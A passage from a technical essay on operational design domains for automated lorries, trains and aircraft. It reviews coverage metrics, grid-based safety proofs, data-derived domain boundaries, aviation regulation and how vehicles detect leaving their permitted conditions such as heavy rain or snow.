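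The detector found small cubes, detected them only intermittently as the edge length approached two metres, and missed larger ones entirely because of the clustering algorithm's default settings. A developer who had tested the category "obstacle on the track" with a one-metre cube would have recorded a pass, but the locomotive would still have driven into an obstacle the size of a wagon. This pattern is also counterintuitive, since most people would expect large obstacles to be easier to detect.

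The same tests revealed other faults. In some runs the locomotive stopped for a cube on the neighbouring track, because its digital map described 1.5 kilometres of route with only 27 points and cut across the curves. When there was no obstacle, it drove past its destination because nobody had implemented the function to stop it there.

Micro-ODDs therefore seem a good way to find faults. Schäfer and Cichon make a larger claim when they suggest that generic volumes could also let developers avoid the issue of completeness with licensing authorities. A cube with a chosen size and position can represent many objects for a detector that responds only to clusters of reflections. It is less clear that a cube can represent a thin pole, a person lying between the rails, or a surface that reflects the laser poorly. A detector trained on camera images would probably depend on still more properties.

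In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes a "uniformity hypothesis", under which a developer subdivides cells until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same cell. This is weaker than requiring every situation in a cell to have the same outcome, and it suits learned systems, which usually make some errors everywhere. Wiesbrock admits that finding such a subdivision systematically is hardly possible with realistic capacities, and recommends making the model as fine as possible.

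An average error rate can hide large differences within a class, as in a hypothetical example from Wiesbrock. A detector on a train is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. It misses people with light skin in one case in 10 billion and people with dark skin in two cases in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate, although the detector is 200 times as likely to miss a person with dark skin. A developer who had not divided the class by skin colour would see only the average.

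### A grid that proves the rest safe

The strongest version of the reply assumes a limit on how fast things can change inside a cell, instead of assuming that the cell is uniform. Suppose the safety of a manoeuvre depends on d measurable coordinates, such as speed, rainfall and distance to an obstacle, each scaled from 0 to 1. Let g(x) be the safety margin at the point x. For the lorry, g(x) could be the distance in metres between its bumper and the obstacle once it stops. The lorry is safe if g(x) is zero or more.

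Suppose also that the margin changes no faster than a known constant L. If the distance between two points is the largest difference in any one coordinate, this means

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · max |xᵢ − yᵢ|

for every pair of points x and y. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous. With L = 5, moving every coordinate by up to a tenth of its range changes the margin by no more than half a metre.

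The developer now tests the lorry on a regular grid and finds a margin of at least m at every grid point. Consider any untested point x, and let r be the greatest distance from such a point to its nearest grid point p. Then

g(x) ≥ g(p) − L·r ≥ m − L·r

which is zero or more provided that r ≤ m/L. The developer therefore needs a grid that leaves no point further than m/L from a test. Along one coordinate, points spaced 2m/L apart achieve this if the first and last are m/L from the ends. That takes L/(2m) points, rounded up, and with d coordinates the whole grid has

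N = ⌈L/(2m)⌉ᵈ

points. With L = 5 and m = 0.5, the permitted distance is 0.1. Five points on each coordinate are enough, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the grid has 5ᵈ points.

The grid's finitely many tests prove the lorry safe at infinitely many untested points. This is an established kind of argument. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that grid-based samples, together with a Lipschitz condition, can give a deterministic guarantee that allows no violations and needs no confidence level. So an infinite number of situations does not by itself prevent coverage, and it is not a good enough reason to reject the reply.

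The size of the grid is a serious obstacle. Ten coordinates need 5¹⁰ points, or about 9.8 million, which one simulator running a test per second could cover in under four months. Twenty coordinates need about 9.5 × 10¹³, which would take a million such simulators three years. *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (2021) finds the same kind of growth by dividing the volume of the whole space by the volume of one small neighbourhood. *ModelGuard* (2021), which validates models while they run, also finds that an evenly spaced grid with a spacing set by L becomes prohibitively large.

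The size of the grid also depends on how fast the margin can change. If it could change ten times as fast, so that L = 50, each coordinate would need 50 points and the grid for ten coordinates would grow from 9.8 million points to about 10¹⁷. A narrow ODD reduces the number of points because it can fix some coordinates and shortens the range of others, so that the margin changes less from one end of the scale to the other. Road type and other attributes without a natural scale need a separate grid for each value.

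The proof also depends on the margin having no sudden jumps. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) derives a similar guarantee for learned models of a physical environment, and notes that it does not hold at a wall. An object moves smoothly until it touches the wall, and then its motion changes at once, so no finite L describes what happens. Automated vehicles contain many such thresholds. If a detector reports an obstacle only above a certain number of laser reflections, the vehicle will brake on one side of the threshold and drive on at the other, and between two neighbouring points the margin can fall from several metres to a collision. The cubes in the Munich simulation show how such a threshold can divide a single category. Estimating L from the test results does not remove this risk, since the jump may lie between two grid points.

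Finally, the d coordinates must include every condition that affects the margin. Suppose the margin also depends on the depth of mud on the road, but the developer ran all 9.8 million tests on clean asphalt. Those tests cover one slice of an eleven-dimensional space, and the inequality does not bound the margin elsewhere in that space, because it was never assumed to hold as mud depth changes. A missing condition can therefore make the proof's conclusion false even if every step is correct. Repeating a test at the same grid point can sometimes reveal such a condition, because different results at identical coordinates mean that something else is affecting the margin.

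### What coverage percentages measure

Practical coverage measures require less than the full grid. In *Operational Design Domain Driven Coverage for the Safety Argument*, Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues (2023) gave an early method for quantifying ODD coverage across several levels of scenario description. The method assumes that the developer knows how often each parameter value occurs, and it adapts k-means clustering, which groups nearby points around centres, to choose a smaller sample of scenarios. In a simplified urban intersection example, it needed significantly fewer scenarios. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, object that the method does not account for complex interactions between parameters.

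Developers need a total to calculate a percentage, which pushes them towards counting types of situation. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, point out that the number of concrete scenarios is virtually infinite, so the percentage covered would not be a good measure. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from more than 40,000 kilometres of driving, filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. They labelled the scenarios with 18 tags for details such as vehicle type and position. Every tag appeared in at least ten scenarios of every category, so tag coverage was 100 per cent.

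De Gelder and colleagues then found that about 75 per cent of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. In the remaining quarter, either there was no other vehicle or none was doing anything that matched one of the ten categories. They note that adding a category for a vehicle with nobody in front of it would bring this measure to 100 per cent as well. Much of the uncovered time may well be uneventful driving on an empty road, but the example shows that adding a broad category can complete the coverage without any new recordings.

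In their study of high-dimensional spaces, Stefani and colleagues examined a system with much simpler inputs, VerticalCAS, an experimental neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five input variables are relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time to their closest approach, and the previous advice. Dividing these into ranges gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. The researchers reduced this to 192,000 by fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice, then to 76,416 by applying two physical constraints.

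The first constraint uses the aircraft's maximum vertical speed to exclude encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to become dangerous in the time available. The second excludes aircraft that are already moving apart vertically. This second exclusion is questionable because mistaken advice could send them back towards each other, and one reason for testing is to find such advice. But most of the reduction came from holding variables constant or ignoring them, which narrows the question without showing that the removed cells are safe.

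The data held 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, which nobody had designed for coverage. The rows reached 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36 per cent) and 2,001 of the 76,416 that remained (2.62 per cent). These figures show that a large number of rows can be concentrated in a small part of the space. The method also lists the empty cells, which a developer can turn into new tests.

Even full coverage would show only that each region was tested. Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once a single data point falls in it, and they state that this does not show that the model behaves correctly there. They refer to an older result from software engineering, that a test can reveal a fault only if it executes the faulty part, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches an observable output. Filling a cell meets only the first of these conditions.

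In the later study of collision avoidance, Stefani and colleagues separate coverage from representativeness, which is whether the data follow the expected distribution. For the other aircraft's heading relative to one's own, the simulations filled 95.29 per cent of the ranges but failed both measures of fit to an even distribution. For relative altitude, they filled 89.65 per cent, and the fit failed on one measure but was good on the other. The expected distributions were expert assumptions that the study adopted to demonstrate the method.

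### Sampling cells by their probability

A team that cannot test every cell thoroughly can divide its effort according to how often each cell occurs. Wiesbrock develops this idea for automatic train operation, starting from an ontology, a formal description of the things that can occur in the ODD, their properties and their relations. The ontology divides the ODD into finitely many classes. Wiesbrock assigns each class a probability, so that a developer can draw tests from the classes in the proportions expected in service.

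Because nobody could enter 241 million probabilities by hand, Wiesbrock asks the modeller only for the frequency of each property on its own and for simple functions that describe dependencies, such as lower temperatures in winter. Algorithms then complete the joint distribution. The result depends on these inputs, but Wiesbrock reports earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models were significantly better than combinatorial ones.

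Measured accuracy depends on the proportions of the categories in the test. For example, an image classifier might recognise 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. With Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the figure is 90.7 per cent. Both testers covered every category and counted correctly, but neither result describes the classifier's performance in Germany. A pairwise suite has the same weakness because it selects combinations without regard to their frequency.

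The number of tests no longer depends on the number of cells. In one of Wiesbrock's formulas, a developer who expects a failure rate p and wants to know it to within ±w needs about

n ≥ (z/w)² · p

random tests, where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Suppose that a train may miss at most one person in a million, and the developer expects half that rate and wants to measure it to within 0.4 in a million. About 12 million tests are enough, whether the ontology has a thousand classes or a billion.

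The developer obtains an average over the modelled ODD, which can be acceptable even if the system fails every time in some rare class. A class that occurs once in a billion situations would most likely not appear in 12 million tests. Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing such cases as unlikely, because in a large fleet unlikely things happen frequently to some vehicle. If 10,000 vehicles each met one new situation a minute for ten hours a day, one of them would meet the one-in-a-billion case about every 167 days.

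## What the written domain leaves out, and what the model learned

Every method of measuring coverage starts from a written list of attributes, so two gaps can exist before the vehicle has driven. Some conditions that affect safety, such as mud on the road, may not be described by any attribute. A trained model may also fail in conditions that the definition does describe, because its behaviour comes from its training data and not from the definition.

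### One traffic sign in each region

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use nested regions to describe the gap between definition and model. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could possibly experience. W contains the ODD, C, which contains M, the part of the ODD that the trained model represents adequately. M contains faulty areas, B, where the model makes errors because of its structure or training. At level 5, C is the same as W.

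Their example is a traffic sign detector in a vehicle for the European market. The table lists their three signs and adds an ordinary one.

| Region | Sign | Inside the ODD? | Can the detector handle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside C | A Chinese sign | No | Nobody has undertaken that it can |
| In C but outside M | A rare sign that appears in only a few training images | Yes | Perhaps not, for lack of data |
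| In B | A sign the model failed to learn because its developers chose the settings with the best overall score | Yes | No |
| In M but outside B | A common sign that the model learned well | Yes | Yes |

An ODD check asks whether the current situation is in C, but the model is reliable only in M with the areas B removed. The two differ throughout

(C \ M) ∪ B

which is the part of the ODD that the model does not cover, together with the faulty areas. Here the coverage premise fails, because the detector may miss a sign without any ODD exit to trigger the fallback. A smaller ODD helps only if it happens to remove the signs that the model handles badly.

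Faulty areas can easily remain after development. If one sign makes up one in 10,000 of the signs in the validation images, a detector that misses it every time loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. A developer who compares settings by overall accuracy would accept that loss for a gain of 0.1 points on common signs, and might never notice it. More images of a rare sign should help in the region outside M, but a fault in B may need a change to the training. The two causes probably overlap a good deal, since a rare sign also has little effect on the overall score.

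A system can also drift out of M while the road and the weather stay the same. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), does not. A stop sign still means stop when a worn camera mount makes the image shake, but the training data may contain no such images. Their other examples include a blurred camera and a software module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. An ODD definition that lists only the vehicle's surroundings covers none of these.

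The boundary of C is fixed in the diagram, so the diagram does not show what the definition omits. If the port lorry's definition has no attribute for mud, C contains the muddy road as well as the clean one. If the training recordings happen to include a harvest, the muddy road may also lie in M, and the model might cope with a condition that nobody listed. Otherwise, the muddy road falls into both gaps.

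### Looking for the model's actual domain

McDermid's slides presented the ODD as a way to create a "defined world" between the open and the closed. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, ask whose definition it is. People write an ODD in terms of road layouts, weather and road users, while a neural network works on arrays of numbers. This difference hardly matters for a mechanical part, because engineers design the part for a range of temperatures and a simple sensor detects when the temperature leaves that range. A human operator also understands the surroundings roughly as the designers did, and can step in when something is wrong. A network that drives by itself has neither such a sensor nor such an operator.

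In one harmless example, the object detector YOLOv5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. The other example is the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The automated driving system repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, lost information about the pedestrian's path, and did not warn the distracted safety driver. ODD definitions ordinarily list pedestrians and cyclists. A writer could add "pedestrian pushing a bicycle", but this would cover only one combination and leave others unlisted.

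Ryan and McDermid therefore argue that tightening the definition, testing more edge cases and training on more data do not remove the mismatch. These steps may "plug a few more holes", but their cost could be out of proportion to the benefit, and they may create false confidence. For example, a team might divide rain into six classes, test each one and report full coverage, when the model actually has difficulty with low-angle reflections from wet asphalt. Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that conditions that are hard for people, such as fog and rain, are also the ones that are hard for the model.

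Engineers would still use the human definition to design the system. They would then probe the trained model to find the domain in which it works, describe the gaps, and use this refined description in the safety analysis. They would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous enough and no other part of the system could handle it better. Knowing the gaps should also help them build better on-road detectors.

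The proposal leaves several problems unsolved. Someone has to translate the model's internal representation into terms that a safety analyst can use. A monitor would have to distinguish a tolerable lapse of one camera frame from a dangerous lapse. Each round of retraining may also move the boundary of the model's domain, so that the safety analysis no longer fits. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the approach is, and they report no trial of it.

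Schäfer and Cichon's small interrogation with cubes revealed a size limit that nobody had written down, but they found it because size was one of the things they had decided to vary. Someone who interrogates an image classifier also has to choose what to change between images, and will usually base that choice on a human idea of what matters. The method can correct false beliefs about the chosen properties, but it is less clear how it would find a property that nobody had thought to vary.

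### Deriving the ODD from recorded data

Another way to rely less on human judgement is to derive the boundary from recordings. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) observe that experts can often state the range of each parameter but not how the parameters depend on one another. A safe landing speed, for instance, depends on weather and visibility, so a definition with separate limits for speed and visibility would allow pairs of values that are unsafe together.

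The method treats each operating condition as a point x with n measured coordinates. The developer sorts the records into those that belong to the ODD and those that definitely do not, and sets some of the first group aside for later. After merging near-duplicates, the developer has a set of anchor points x₁ to x_N. Each anchor has an affinity function, or kernel, that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

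αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The matrix Σᵢ sets how wide the function is in each direction. The method calculates these widths from the distances between neighbouring anchors, so an isolated anchor has a narrower influence than one in a crowd. The affinities then combine into one:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

A condition is inside the derived ODD if its affinity α(x) is at least a threshold ζ. The developer uses the records held back at the start to set ζ so that a future record of the same kind has at most a chosen probability of falling outside. If the affinity is too high at any point known to be outside, the method narrows the most influential kernels until the affinity there is low enough.

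Suppose the lorry's developer has two recordings, in rain of 1 and 2 millimetres an hour, and measures nothing else. The default rule gives each kernel a width of about 0.5. At 1.5 millimetres an hour, halfway between the anchors, each kernel contributes 0.61, and the combined affinity is 1 − 0.39² ≈ 0.85. At 2.5 millimetres an hour, one kernel contributes 0.61 and the other 0.01, so the combined affinity is about 0.61. With a threshold of 0.8, rain of 1.5 millimetres an hour is inside the domain and rain of 2.5 is outside, although nobody wrote a limit for rain.

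Christensen and colleagues prove that the adjustment for excluded points always finishes. Its result does not depend on the order of the records or, with suitable scaling, on the choice of units. Their main theorem is that, under stated assumptions, the volume of the region where the derived ODD and the true one disagree shrinks to zero as the number of anchors grows. This is a strong result for a method that assumes no particular shape for the boundary. But it concerns only volume in the limit, and with any finite set of recordings a small but dangerous region can remain on the wrong side of the boundary.

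The method did well on irregularly shaped synthetic domains, whose true boundaries are known. Each score is the overlap between the derived and true regions divided by their combined area, so 1 is a perfect match. The method scored 0.855 on a domain made of two separate blobs and 0.775 on a banana-shaped one, while the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data, scored 0.488 and 0.338. A domain with five parameters and sparse data was much harder. At a fixed threshold, the method scored at most 0.029 with the default rule for kernel width and up to 0.591 with a narrower setting. A road vehicle's ODD would normally have many more than five parameters.

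The aviation test used a vertical collision avoidance system, like the one Stefani and colleagues examined, and a horizontal counterpart. The data provided 622,110 anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Christensen and colleagues classified a million new samples for each system and compared the results with the known ODD. More than 99 per cent of the samples the method accepted were inside the ODD. But at the calibrated threshold, it rejected about 41 per cent of the samples inside the vertical system's ODD and 54 per cent of those inside the horizontal system's, mainly because the recordings did not cover large parts of either domain.

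Rejecting too much is safer than accepting too much, but a lorry that treated half its legitimate conditions as ODD exits would be of little use for delivering parts. In another experiment, the researchers tested whether the method could detect a gap in the data by removing a region from the vertical system's records and testing points inside it. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of these points, and the kernel method 4.2 per cent. When the researchers also gave the kernel method points from the region marked as exclusions, its figure fell to 0.55 per cent.

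### A missing parameter stays missing

All of these results concern only the measured parameters. If the lorry records only rainfall, light and speed, a trip on a muddy road can have the same coordinates as one on clean asphalt, and the method merges the two records before it builds the kernels. Deriving the ODD from data thus replaces the written verdict with a calculated one, but still uses the same incomplete description of the situation.

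As on a test grid, different results at identical coordinates can still reveal that a variable is missing. If the lorry skids only on the muddy trip, a developer might label that record as outside the ODD and the clean one as inside. The same point would then be in both groups, which the method does not allow. Christensen and colleagues leave such conflicts to whoever manages the data. Relabelling one of the records would meet the algorithm's requirement but remove the evidence of the missing variable. It is safer to ask what differed between the two trips and start measuring it.

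Christensen and colleagues also point out that the derived ODD shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe, so it includes unsafe conditions that were recorded and excludes safe ones that were not. They have not tested what happens when conditions in service differ from those in development, or when some labels are wrong. They present the result as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case, to support expert definitions rather than replace them. They avoided using neural networks to draw the boundary because a learned detector would need its own ODD.

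Their test for comparing two ODDs can also miss omissions. It counts two ODDs as similar if they generate the same set of outputs, apart from negligible sets of inputs. In one of their examples, a domain with two parameters is similar to a domain with only one, because the outputs of both run from 0 to 2. The test is useful for some comparisons, but a match does not show that both definitions include the same hazards.

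### Arguing that a definition is complete enough

Nobody can list everything, so engineers who build a safety case have to argue that their definition is complete enough. Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024) do this for a fully automated train in *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain*. They consider an inadequate ODD a major safety concern for the whole development because the requirements, tests and safety case all depend on it, and they conclude that the definition must be complete and consistent. They claim evidence of "sufficient completeness and consistency" for their own approach, which covers both writing and maintaining the definition. Sufficient completeness is achievable, but claiming it requires a standard for what the definition has to be sufficient for.

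In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins of the University of York say that a definition of the operating context needs enough detail for the safety analysis. They reject classifying every conceivable object by size, clothing, colour and texture, because the list would become unmanageable and most of it would have no effect on safety. It could also lead engineers to build abilities that the system does not need.

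Their alternative begins with a coarse description and adds detail only when the analysis requires it. The description covers the surroundings, the system's capabilities, and the scenarios in which it will use them. After each design decision, engineers update all three parts, analyse the hazards that arise from their combination, and write safety requirements.

Osborne and Hawkins tried this on a robot that carries small packages around an office. The first version of its domain included little more than rooms, corridors, stairs, a lift, walls, floors and doors, with the stairs and toilets out of bounds. The hazard analysis then showed that the robot had to detect moving objects within a set distance, and that some stationary objects might be hard for the available sensors to detect. Once the team had chosen the sensors, they added three such objects to the domain: a cardboard box, an office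 chair with five castors and a transparent container. In laboratory tests under different lighting, no single sensor could detect all three in every condition. The team therefore required at least two forms of sensing for working in the dark.

A coarse category can cover objects that nobody has named. At the start, the robot only has to keep a safe distance from anything in its way, without knowing what it is. An inflatable arch across a corridor would count as a static object, even though no list mentions arches. But a category does not help with an object that the sensors fail to detect, such as the transparent container.

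Osborne and Hawkins handle weather in a similar way, by asking what it does to the system. Moisture may matter because it makes the floor slippery or because it obscures a lens, and engineers need to describe whichever effect applies. For the lorry, an attribute for grip would cover mud, oil and wet leaves without naming them. It would not cover leaves that hide the lane markings, because those affect the cameras rather than the grip. Describing effects makes the list shorter and more general, but someone still has to think of each effect.

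The York method always requires a complete safety analysis, but not a complete list. Osborne and Hawkins say that a model of the domain need only be as detailed as necessary. This is a better requirement because analysts can take each element of a model and ask systematically how it might deviate. However, they cannot do this for an element missing from the model, and no procedure proves that they have thought of every deviation. Osborne and Hawkins had tried the method on only one application, and they acknowledge that it did not yet fit into established safety engineering.

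### Layered domains in aviation

Aviation engineers can separate what a whole system must handle from what a learned model inside it may receive. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts with the operational domain of the aircraft, such as the combinations of altitude and speed at which it can fly, and allocates part of it to each layer below. One layer is the machine learning constituent, made up of one or more models and the ordinary software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. Each model has its own ODD, which is often smaller than the constituent's.

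Their example is a function for take-off. Speeds are Mach numbers, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound.

| Domain | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 feet |
| Model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 feet |
| Constituent, as operated with heavy cargo aircraft | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 feet |

The model's domain stops at sea level because there are too few data on take-offs from lower airports. A take-off at −500 feet is therefore within the constituent's ODD but outside the model's domain. The constituent must detect this input, keep it from the model, and pass the task to an alternative function. Separating the two domains in this way lets developers handle a known shortage of data with a requirement on ordinary software. The same approach would be sensible for road vehicles when developers know they have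 neglected a rare sign.

The last row of the table shows an error in the specification. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, and if nobody intended to exclude them, the limit is wrong. This error is fairly easy to find because the recorded speeds lie outside the specified range.

A missing parameter is harder to find. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that are inside an ODD only because its definition lacks a parameter that would have excluded them. In the take-off example, the definition includes altitude and speed but not air temperature. Warmer air lowers the Mach number, so the model can receive a value that looks ordinary but is wrong for the conditions. At 14,000 feet and Mach 0.3, it produces the response appropriate to Mach 0.225, and both points are well inside the permitted range.

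Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not detect such data in operation, because if it could, the developers would already have included the relevant feature among the parameters. This seems too pessimistic for their own example, since aircraft routinely measure air temperature and the developers had merely left it out. They allow that a system can sometimes detect the effect of novel data, when the model's output leaves its permitted range. Otherwise they rely on developers to identify the parameters carefully, and on testing and experience in service to reveal any they missed.

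The model's ODD in this scheme also differs slightly from Hodge and colleagues' region M, which is wherever the model in fact works. Engineers declare the limit at sea level because they know where their data end, but the model could still have a fault at Mach 0.2 and 5,000 feet, in the middle of its declared domain. Kaakai and colleagues recognise this possibility and suggest detecting regions of poor performance and switching to another function there. The layers specify what to do about a fault once someone has found it, but finding it still requires testing or the kind of interrogation that Ryan and McDermid propose.

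European regulation has adopted the layers. EASA's March 2024 guidance requires an operational domain for the system and an ODD for each machine learning constituent. The agency said it would at first accept no supervised learning at the highest levels of criticality, because methods of meeting some of its hardest objectives did not yet exist. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note that developers receive no further guidance on how to define these domains, and offer a tabular language for defining them.

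The rules are still in draft. In November 2025, EASA published proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and Matt Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal would apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed new issue of its guidance, which for the first time explores advanced automation with no human user present. Comments on it closed on 12 August.

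In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) said it expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask applicants where the boundaries of that domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the tests include abnormal and edge cases. It also suggests asking how the applicant will detect drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. An applicant could give exact boundaries for altitude and speed at take-off but forget air temperature. The question about unexpected behaviour is the most likely to expose the omission, although by then the aircraft would be in service.

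## Detecting that a listed limit has been crossed

The containment premise requires a system to stay inside its written conditions or to notice when it has left them. Noticing should be easiest when the definition lists the limit, because the developer then knows what the system has to measure. Unlisted conditions need other methods. Even with a listed limit, the vehicle can apply it only if it can estimate its current operational domain (COD), and a precisely written limit can be hard to measure from a moving lorry.

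### From a sensor reading to an alarm

Suppose the rain on the port lorry's route rises from one millimetre an hour to four, past the limit of 2.5. A sensor on the windscreen detects the drops, and software estimates the rate of rainfall from its signal. The software then compares the estimate with the limit, checks whether the excess is large or long enough to count as an exit, and raises the alarm if so.

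Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, write the comparison formally for a car that parks itself. Each limit has the form attr ⋈ d, where ⋈ stands for =, <, >, ≤ or ≥, and a function I gives the attribute's value at a particular time and place. For the lorry, this becomes

limit: rain ≤ 2.5

current value: I(rain, 2:55 p.m., lorry's position) = 4

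A computer can compare the two numbers perfectly. The hard part is I, because the vehicle has only an estimate of it.

Some attributes are easy to estimate. A clock gives the time of day, and a satellite position with a good map gives the road type. Others, such as ambient light, are much harder. The parking study divides ambient light into classes that run from below 0.0001 lux on an overcast night to above 107 lux in sunlight, a range of about a million to one, and an ordinary vehicle camera probably could not separate the darkest classes. The vehicle can also receive an attribute's value by radio from sensors elsewhere. Khastgir allows for this but calls data quality and latency essential for such systems. The sensor's location matters too, because the rain at a weather station five miles away may differ from the rain at the lorry.

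Simply comparing an estimate with the limit also ignores the estimate's error. If the lorry's software estimates 2.3 millimetres an hour, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.3, there is about one chance in four that the true rate is above the 2.5 limit. A developer who wants that chance to be no more than 5 per cent has to raise the alarm when the estimate reaches about 2.0. The lorry then can't drive in some conditions that its ODD permits, though a better sensor would let it drive in some of them.

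Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance calculate how likely the object detector is to work correctly in the present conditions, and how uncertain that figure is, instead of giving a yes or no answer. They enter the measured conditions into a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, which also contains what the developers know about the data and the detector. This suits conditions that worsen gradually, though someone still has to choose the probability below which the car should stop.

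### Rain, wind and snow at the vehicle

Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres. Khastgir therefore warns that the rate at the vehicle's exact location may be significantly higher than the stated average, which might be taken over a minute at a rain gauge or across one pixel of a rainfall radar.

The choice can decide whether an exit has happened at all. Suppose a squall drops rain on the lorry at 6 millimetres an hour for 20 seconds, followed by 40 seconds at 0.6. The average for the minute is

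(20 × 6 + 40 × 0.6) / 60 = 2.4 millimetres an hour

which is inside the ODD. At 50 miles an hour, the lorry has nevertheless driven about 450 metres in rain at more than twice its limit. If its cameras fail in such rain, the monitor has made no mistake, because the definition itself allowed the squall.

Averaging also delays the alarm. If the rain jumps from one millimetre an hour to four and stays there, a one-minute moving average takes 30 seconds to pass 2.5, and the lorry travels another 670 metres in that time. A ten-minute average takes five minutes, during which the lorry travels 6.7 kilometres. A shorter window reacts sooner but also responds to brief splashes, such as spray from a passing coach.

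Wind has a similar problem. The wind classes in Khastgir's taxonomy strictly refer to measurements ten metres above open flat ground, but a sensor on the lorry sits lower, in air that the cab has disturbed. Its reading also includes the airflow caused by the lorry's own motion. In a headwind of 13.8 metres per second, the top of the "strong breeze" class, a lorry at 50 miles an hour meets air at about 36 metres per second. A 5 per cent error in measuring that speed is 1.8 metres per second, more than half the width of the class.

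Snow is harder still, because Khastgir grades it by "human-inferred" visibility, which a person has to judge when snow alone is clearly limiting the view. A vehicle cannot measure this directly, so its developer has to find out which camera or laser readings correspond to a person's judgement. Two people might disagree when the visibility is close to 500 metres, where heavy snow begins. At night or on a winding road, there may be no 500-metre view to judge.

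Khastgir chose this qualitative scale because meaningful snowfall rates are difficult to define and the harm may depend more on how fast snow builds up on surfaces. A system could therefore correctly classify snowfall as moderate while ice covers its sensors. For fog, a better measure is the meteorological optical range, the distance over which the air reduces a standard beam of light to 5 per cent of its original strength. Instruments can measure it without a human observer. But any measure of visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, so it may be a poor guide to what a radar can detect.

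### A safety argument for automated trucks

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, set out how a developer could argue that a truck handles ODD exits safely. Their trucks drive themselves between logistics hubs. The ODD allows motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. Loba and colleagues treat exits as inevitable in an open environment, so their main claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Three narrower claims support it:

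- G1.1: the system correctly classifies the current values of the ODD attributes.
- G1.2: it compares them with the permitted conditions and recognises an exit.
- G1.3: once it has recognised an exit, it carries out a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition.

G1.1 then divides into a claim about road type and a claim about snowfall. The division is useful because the two claims need very different evidence. A developer might support the road-type claim by checking the map and the truck's position, but would need many reliably labeled recordings of snow to support the snowfall claim.

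The general template that Loba and colleagues started with lacked G1.3, so they added it when they adapted the template to the trucks. Without G1.3, the argument would have shown that the truck recognises an exit but not that it responds to one. They take the omission as a sign that a template needs more rigorous development, and recommend correcting the template as well as the individual argument.

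The example is deliberately small and contains no test results. Its most practical idea is to keep checking the claims with safety performance indicators after the trucks enter service. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and crossing the threshold casts doubt on a claim. For the snowfall claim, Loba and colleagues suggest the false negative rate, the share of snowfall cases that the system fails to detect. If the rate is too high, engineers look for the cause. They may find that the threshold was unrealistic, or they may have to narrow the ODD or change the sensors.

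The miss rate is the right measure, but the truck cannot determine it alone, because it cannot log heavy snow that it fails to detect. Someone has to compare its log with video or with data from weather stations or another sensor. Under Khastgir's classes, the correct classification also depends on a person's estimate of visibility.

Collecting enough cases also takes time. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, a developer needs 59 independent exits into heavy snow with no misses, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If each truck meets such snow once per 1,000 hours of driving, that takes 59,000 hours, or about two months of winter for 100 trucks each driving ten hours a day. Any change to the snow detector could mean restarting the count.

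### Reading attributes from camera images

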